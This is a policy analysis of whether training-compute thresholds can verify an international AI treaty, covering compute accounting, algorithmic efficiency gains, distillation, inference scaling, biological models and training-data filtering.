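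Power sensors support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much a data centre computed in total, subtract the work that its owner has declared and verified, and see how much is left. The errors can be large compared with a treaty threshold. Dean and Larsen hoped to limit the error in their form of accounting to about 6 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would leave the equivalent of 6,000 chips unexplained, enough to reach 10^25 operations in 49 days. More data centres would increase the unexplained amount.

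The methods that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a government that broke a treaty with a project that size would have to keep many people quiet. It is hard to predict how many would speak up, especially if the government chose them for loyalty and watched them. AI may also reduce the number of people needed. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty takes effect.

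### What was ready in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are available now. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the owner of the chips isn't trying to fool it. Counting operations on the chip itself still needs research, with an estimated 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough chips have the feature.

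Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with physical access to declared data centres could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The parties could also agree to switch some chips off, which is far easier to check than what running chips are computing.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal connections but a slow external one, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to exchange training updates. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. Given Rahman's results, the limit would probably have to be well below 100 megabits per second. It would not stop training within a group, where 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about 230 days.

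Inspectors under a treaty signed in 2026 could have verified how many chips a declared data centre held and whether they were switched on, but they would have had no reliable way to verify how much compute went into a particular model at a large, busy site whose owner was determined to hide it.

### What inspection would expose

The secrets at risk depend on how much the inspectors need to see. Even counting chips reveals where the data centres are and something about their security. A rival could use that information to plan an attack, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Monitoring devices are more worrying because they could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, keep the devices off the internet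 and take apart a random sample.

Checking a training run exposes much more, because the transcript contains the data, the training methods and the model's parameters. A rival who stole the methods could train better models, and one who stole the parameters would have the model itself, including any weapons skills it had. The state that owns the model could lose more from such a theft than from disclosing a weapons test.

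A leaked capability test is usually more dangerous than a leaked list of data centres, which would be little help to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. Coaching is also less of a problem for compute thresholds than for capability tests, because knowing how operations are counted doesn't make a training run smaller. Compute verification would still need some secrecy. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their checks for forged training transcripts secret, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

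To protect the transcript, Shavit proposes repeating the training segments on a "trusted cluster", a small, offline set of computers that both sides trust. The developer would load the data there, and the inspectors would learn only whether the checks had succeeded. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and run the machines, while the developer's side guards the room and controls what information leaves it.

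A trusted cluster would weaken one of the main arguments for using compute instead of capability tests. Shavit notes that the same machines could run agreed benchmarks on the finished model. If they could also keep the questions secret from the developer, they could run a sealed weapons test. Compute is much easier to verify than capability when inspectors only need to count chips or check that they are switched off. Once inspectors must examine a training run in detail, both approaches depend on computers that two rivals trust.

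## How algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute threshold

Even if inspectors could count every operation in every training run, a fixed threshold would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If a treaty set its limit at 10^26 FLOP in 2026, a run well below that limit might by 2029 produce the kind of model that the negotiators had meant to cover.

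Some of the savings come from the design of the network. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced older designs such as the LSTM. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this switch was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 46. Other savings come from training methods. Many developers made their models too large for the amount of training text until a 2022 paper showed that they should increase both together. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change, known as Chinchilla scaling, cut the compute needed at the largest scales by a factor of 2 to 4.

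Better data also improves training efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset whose makers claim a tenfold efficiency gain, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of each other.

### How fast the requirement falls

A simple formula describes the effect:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor. At g = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start needs 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years, which is about 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

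The same calculation applies to the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a site of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. The table shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same 290 days.

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 1,000 H100s are enough |
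|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 year |

At g = 3, the run would fit on about 3,300 chips after a year, roughly the size of the largest site that the satellite classifier missed. About a year after that, it would fit on 1,000. Chips also get faster, so the actual counts would be lower.

Once more efficient algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the developer might have no reason to hide the run, since it is legal under a limit of 10^26. The parties could lower the limit to 10^25 to cover the run again, but inspectors would then have to find sites with 1,000 chips. Efficiency gains therefore push a treaty towards a threshold that either misses dangerous models or is too low to enforce by satellite.

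The cost falls faster than the compute. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, matching a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million after 2.1 years at g = 3, which many more organisations could afford.

Some of the erosion happens before a treaty begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagines its draft agreement taking effect one to two years after it was written. At g = 3, a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24, so a limit meant to fall slightly below these models might allow equally capable models from the first day.

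The formula assumes that g is constant, that it is the same for every capability, and that everyone has the latest methods. The last assumption matters a great deal when the states are rivals. If one state's developers are three times as efficient as the other's and keep their methods secret, they can train a much better model under the same treaty threshold.

### The historical baseline

Ho and colleagues estimated g from the record of published language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, two long-established test texts. They then fitted a formula in which loss depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the date:

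loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × years)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues estimated. The two exponential terms describe how much loss falls each year when N and D stay the same. From these terms, the researchers worked out how much smaller a model and its dataset could become each year without increasing loss.

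"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, about 2.7, often rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Over three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 6 at the low end of that range and about 250 at the high end. Two states could therefore cite the same paper and disagree about whether a threshold set three years ago still served its purpose.

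The interval reflects only part of the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted results they had held back gave a wider range, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and use more compute at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improved a model. The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years, but the researchers observed no gain that large between any two models in their data.

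Hernandez and Brown took a more direct measurement in an earlier study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warn that such figures leave out the progress that first makes a capability possible. Efficiency may improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards. This is a problem for a treaty that sets its limit with future weapons skills in mind, because nobody can measure g for a skill that no model has yet.

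### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain, but their small-scale experiments could not account for most of it. They trained small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The components and the switch from the LSTM together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

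This seems to be because the most important inventions help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a poor loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and got a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling contributed another factor of 3.7 and the remaining changes 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. That is a g of 2.1, compared with the 2.83 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues.

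On these figures, a tenfold fall takes 3.1 years instead of 2.2. The figures also give reason to doubt that g is a single number. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a decade of better algorithms might have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better hardware. The estimated rate also depends on the starting point. Ever larger mixture-of-experts models seem to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Setting a treaty threshold requires an estimate of how fast methods will improve on those in use at signing, and a trend that starts from the networks of 2012 may overstate that rate.

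The lower estimate also has weaknesses. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result for 2023 is a long extrapolation that depends on small differences in slope. The researchers left better data and tokenisers out of the total because they thought them too uncertain. The analysis stops in 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

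Scale dependence would protect a treaty only against future methods that don't work below its compute limit. Someone training a small model in secret would benefit less from new methods, but the thresholds in the main proposals allow much larger runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times as large as the one for which the researchers calculated the 352-fold gain, so it would get the full benefit of every method in the study.

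*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, shows what this would look like in an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A is 100, a developer limited to a T of 10 has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the developer has too little compute to use the better algorithms. With a T of 200, doubling A doubles capability from 20,000 to 40,000. If AI worked this way, better algorithms would not weaken a treaty that held T below A.

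The same paper gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scales because they were scaling up and looking for methods that would help. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work below it. Past data can't settle this because nobody has yet capped training compute and observed how researchers responded. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers couldn't increase training compute. Davidson also notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported "no foreseeable bottlenecks", which is evidence against a slowdown.

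### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), a LessWrong commenter, quotes the company's statement that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less" and says McCandlish confirmed that the total includes post-training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models.

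The disclosure is strong evidence that the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would, on its own, miss most of a leading developer's models from 2026. A treaty with the same threshold would miss them too.

Anthropic's figure is much weaker evidence about how fast efficiency is improving. Calculating that rate, g, requires the training compute of two equally capable models from different dates, and Anthropic gave only a rough upper limit on total training compute for one year. Some of the models may also have gained part of their ability through distillation from a larger model, and the total might not include that model's compute.

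The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10^27, based on Anthropic's chip supply. That guess could still be right, but Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models and now believes that several of them used less than 10^26. A rival state relying on similar outside estimates could have made the same mistake.

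The disclosure supports the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's own framework, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, a fixed threshold covers a less efficient developer's model but misses an equally capable one from Anthropic.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan, in the post that included Anthropic's loss curve, said he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold for single runs doesn't limit a developer's total compute. In a year, a site with 100,000 H100s could do twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 125,000 experiments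 of 10^22 FLOP, each far below the threshold.

### What falling loss can show

OpenAI's loss data covers a longer period. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

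This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold. In simplified form, loss depends on efficiency and compute together:

loss = floor + k / (efficiency × compute)^γ

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and k and γ are constants. Tripling efficiency has the same effect on loss as tripling compute, so a fall in loss shows only that their product, effective compute, has grown. OpenAI did not publish the compute used to train each model, and without it nobody can tell how much of the growth came from efficiency and how much from compute.

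Converting loss into effective compute is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a γ of 0.093 in their own experiments. At that value, reducing the gap between loss and its floor by 10 percent would take about 3.1 times as much effective compute. They cite another study with a γ of 0.154, at which the same reduction would take about 2.0 times as much. Neither value comes from OpenAI's models or its code.

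A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used the extra compute it already had. The rapid fall would then partly reflect delayed progress, and projecting it forward as a yearly rate would be a mistake.

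Measurement problems may exaggerate the change too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produces fewer tokens, loss per token rises. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small.

Anthropic's curve bends less sharply. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. But the later rate compares a released model with an internal one, whereas Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of their fit.

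When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, broad measures of capability did not speed up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's earlier progress may have come more from improving this skill, and its recent progress more from pretraining. If so, loss understated progress before 2026 and overstates the acceleration since.

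The best evidence that efficiency has been improving faster comes from METR's report on Anthropic in autumn 2026. dprkay (2026), another LessWrong commenter, quotes METR as "confident" that the faster growth in Anthropic's capability scores did not come from faster scaling of training compute. METR could publish very little of the data behind this conclusion. dprkay replotted the published scores and found that they also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The error bars were wide enough to allow several other patterns.

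Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods from 2026 are worth about a factor of 3, before any gains from post-training. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the same year, puts the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate was 5 to 40 percent for pretraining up to 2023. If training compute still grows 4.1-fold a year, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, a 60 percent share would imply a g of at least 8. That calculation combines a guess with an older trend, so it mainly shows that g = 10 is not an absurd assumption. MIRI also says that recent data suggest a trend much faster than threefold a year, but gives no figure.

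The estimates may soon be out of date. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much larger. If g were 3 in a treaty's first year and 6 in its second, the compute requirement would fall 18-fold in two years, compared with ninefold if g stayed at 3.

### Why the largest developers may still get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better training methods. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone who can use the methods can train a better model with the compute they already have. Because this includes the developers with the most chips, they can keep their lead and usually reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

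Suppose the largest developer uses 10^27 FLOP for a training run and a smaller one uses 10^25. If efficiency triples every year for both, the largest developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute. The smaller developer can reach a capability that first appeared at 10^27 FLOP after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2, years. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, it takes two years.

A good reason to keep watching the largest runs is that inspectors who see a new danger there have some time to warn others and prepare defences before it spreads. Gundlach and colleagues found that larger developers gain more from new algorithms, which strengthens the case.

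But the argument works better for an early warning system than for a limit. A model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent is just as dangerous when a rival has a better model. Relative strength matters more in cyber operations, where a leader that uses its stronger model for defence may find and fix flaws before an attacker can use them.

A treaty that bans the largest runs also removes much of the warning, because nobody can legally train models above the limit to find out what they can do. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP, the size of a run may no longer show who is ahead. The leader might instead be whoever has done the most experiments and kept the results secret.

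### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's research restrictions would limit monitored training runs to algorithms from before the agreement. They are meant to slow the algorithmic progress that weakens a fixed threshold. If they worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the threshold would never need to fall.

Besides its gamble on the 10^24 limit, MIRI is betting that 10^22 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence, even using methods developed illegally after the agreement begins. The hundredfold gap between the two limits is a margin for secret research. That margin would last 4.2 years at g = 3 and two years at g = 10, but a ban that drove most researchers out of the field should slow progress well below either rate.

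Inspectors would find algorithmic research much harder to see than training. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures using runs as small as around 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can complete in less than half a minute. Developing a new idea may take no more equipment than a whiteboard, and the finished method can fit in a few pages of code that are easy to hide.

A list of approved algorithms makes the task easier, because inspectors can compare a declared run's code with the list instead of searching for researchers. They would still have to decide when a change to an old method makes it a new one. Data is harder to regulate. Ho and colleagues could not tell how much of the progress they measured came from better data and how much from better use of it, and inspectors would have the same difficulty. MIRI says that its restrictions would limit improvements in data quality only "to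 some extent". The list also doesn't help with training runs on hidden chips, because nobody checks their code.

Scale dependence would help inspectors. If important methods look unimpressive in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, researchers working in secret without large clusters might discard them. A compute cap would then restrict some research without anyone having to monitor it. Inspectors could rely on this less if researchers started looking for methods suited to small scales, or if AI systems could do AI research. MIRI warns that research restrictions would be harder to verify once many people had access to such systems.

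Another proposal, Plan A, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to backslashN, it would make algorithmic advances public, because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Inspectors would then not have to search for secret research, and neither side could build a hidden lead in efficiency. But everyone would also have the latest methods, so the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find would shrink at the full rate of g. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that small, unmonitored clusters might become dangerous much sooner than Plan A assumed. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan allowed for, and that a pause could not last as long.

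## Whether training compute tracks weapons-relevant capability

A treaty that uses a compute threshold in place of secret tests of AI models' weapons-relevant capabilities can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, or cover a harmless one trained with a lot.

Measuring how often each error occurs would require weapons-test scores and training compute for the same models. Governments and companies keep most of the scores private, and according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), most developers of well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute. The public evidence therefore comes largely from harmless stand-ins for weapons tests and from outside estimates of compute.

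Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Governments had given no reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

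That comparison is weaker evidence against a compute threshold than it looks, because training compute depends on more than the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. BLOOM was also about two years older, so part of the difference in performance comes from better methods. Hooker's argument is stronger for improvements that add little to training compute, such as better data and extra computation when people use the model.

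### Biological models that need little compute

General-purpose thresholds miss nearly all specialised biological models. These include protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and narrower tools that predict a protein's shape or design a new one. A small group of these models predicts properties of pathogens, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* singles out this group because it could be misused.

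According to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $10,000. The EU's compute threshold is 27,000 times higher.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to close this gap with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the limit, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research trained with an estimated 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the limit, while RoseTTAFold was 270 times below it.

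The limit would have covered more of the larger models over time. Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of the leading protein language models was growing 3.7-fold a year, so a series of models that started at a tenth of the limit would cross it in under two years. Compute for the leading specialised tools was growing only 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, successors to RoseTTAFold would need about seven years to reach 10^23. Both growth rates are rough because only 163 of the 361 models in the database have compute estimates.

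The word "primarily" left another gap. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, had protein and gene databases in its training data, but most of the data was text, so the limit probably didn't cover it. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be trained on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without being covered by either limit, because the biological data would be a minority of the total and the order's general limit was 10^26 FLOP.

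Negotiators could lower the biological limit, but inspectors would struggle to enforce a lower one. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips would take about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP but 16 hours to match RoseTTAFold's training compute.

Compute may also be the wrong thing to limit in biology. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, biological models show only modest or inconsistent gains from scale, and experts suspect that they lack data more than compute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the role of data directly by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. By the usual formula for estimating training compute,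 the largest model took only about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

Larger models did better on a standard prediction task. But for models trained without viral proteins, scaling up brought 99 percent of the usual improvement on other proteins and only 36 percent on viral ones (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 60 percent). A treaty based on which sequences a developer used might therefore work better than one based on the number of training operations. The parties would first have to agree on which sequences matter, and a detailed list could guide someone to the most dangerous ones.

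Many of these tools are already public, and a limit on future training would leave them in circulation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the best in detail. Judging by the percentages in the review and in the survey by Bengio and colleagues, about 13 of the 57 had high potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how easy it was to get. In a separate survey of 375 tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards.

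### Distilled models

Distillation can pass many of a large model's abilities to a small one whose own training takes far less compute. Whether a treaty covers the small model depends on which compute the treaty counts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by a "teacher" model. The teacher has 200 billion parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. Training the small model takes 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

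| What the treaty counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.8 × 10^23 | No |
| Training the small model and generating its data | 5.8 × 10^23 | No |
| Both of these and training the teacher | About 10^26 | Yes |

The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so on a plain reading it follows the second rule and does not capture this model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised), a proposal for hard limits on AI development, follows the third rule, which counts a distilled model's compute as including that of the larger model that supplied its data.

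The third rule would be hard to apply. A developer who buys a teacher model's answers from another company may not know how much compute that company used to train it, and a rival state's inspectors would know even less. The rule would also cover many models that lack weapons-relevant capability, such as a simple customer-service chatbot distilled from a large model. And since much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, the parties would have to decide how much of it a model can learn from before the compute behind that text counts toward the model's total.

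### Gains that training compute barely registers

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the ways of improving a finished model into five types:

- teaching it to use tools such as a web browser
- prompting it better
- scaffolding, or software that organises its work on a task
- choosing the best of several answers
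- generating better data for further training

One study compared improvements to AI models by their "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would bring the same improvement. According to Epoch AI's summary, some improvements were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

Training compute thresholds poorly capture capability gained after pretraining, even when they count the compute used for those improvements. A developer who pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1 percent of that compute to improve it stays below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The gains vary from task to task, so they could be larger or smaller for weapons work than for other tasks.

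In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such techniques to improve most models but not to let any model skip several generations of scaling. The shift to reasoning models, which may have improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, has since weakened that view.

Post-training may also be taking a larger share of the compute. In the cases Heim and Koessler had seen, fine-tuning added at most about 14 percent to pretraining compute, except for one small robotics model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and MIRI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 suggests that post-training added perhaps a fifth. A treaty that counts post-training would include that addition, but a fifth more compute is still far less than a tenfold gain.

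Training compute thresholds do not count inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that someone could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it compute for longer on each task. The performance of a model about as good as GPT-4 might stop improving long before its inference compute had increased 100,000-fold, though Ord also cites a test in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase.

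Adding inference compute to the total would not help, because a single dangerous project needs so little of it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion operations per token. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take roughly 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two millionths of the model's training compute. A treaty could instead limit the rate at which anyone runs a model. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. That cap would restrict a service with millions of users but not one person making a thousand attempts.

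### When developers added safeguards

Developers' safety reports show roughly when general-purpose models became a concern. According to Heim and Koessler, some companies were still reporting in 2024 that their models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP had no dangerous capabilities. If those reports were right, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered several models that were not dangerous at the time.

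*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes three statements from 2025 that mark a change in how developers assess their models. Google DeepMind wrote in its report on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that a revised model could, within the next few months, reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

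None of the three statements includes a figure for training compute. One outside observer now thinks several models in the same series as Claude Opus 4 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Opus 4 did too, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed a model whose developer could not rule out a weapons-relevant capability. The statements also don't prove that the models are dangerous, since a developer may be unable to rule out a capability that a model lacks.

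The figures for cyber capabilities are no more certain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the training compute of the models they restricted in June 2026 after the American government intervened.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited research that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous requests in biology, cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that puts the gap at four months. These figures describe general ability, so they do not show when an open-weight model first matched Claude Opus 4 on biological tests. MIRI estimates that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold.

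If open models continue to trail the closed leaders by about four months, a threshold that covers only the leaders gives governments about four months' warning. That gap may shrink further. A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) presents a forecast by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson that the largest developers will gain less and less from extra compute, so models built with modest resources will catch up.

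### Large models without dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can learn much less about weapons than other models trained with the same amount of compute. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's data unfiltered. For a second, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a specialist list. For a third, they used a milder filter in the last stage of training, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. They repeated a little of the filtered models' data to replace what was missing, so each model used about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

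The researchers then tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. In the first version, the model picks one of four answers shown together. In the second, it rates each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on either version.

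| Model | Four answers shown | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, both filters reduced the models' scores to about chance, while general knowledge hardly changed. However, the models were small, and the questions test factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with a project.

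Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much larger effect with a more precise filter. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

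Both effects grew with model size. If the factor of 7,000 held for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the filtered model would have about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The experiments used far less compute than that, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons design.

A compute threshold would treat the filtered and unfiltered models alike. That is an error if the treaty is about what a model can do today, but it may be sensible if the treaty is about what its owner could soon make it do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. Further training can also restore what a filter removed, if someone has suitable data. This cost Maiwald and colleagues at most about $80 in chip time for their own models, and they estimate that it would cost less than $100 for O'Brien's.

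After this extra training, Maiwald's filtered models performed almost as well on viral proteins as unfiltered models of the same size. Training compute was therefore a poor guide to how well the filtered models performed at first, but a fairly good guide to how well they could perform after brief further training. Filtering offers a rival state little reassurance if the model's owner is a government with its own weapons scientists and data.

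### What a treaty would have to count

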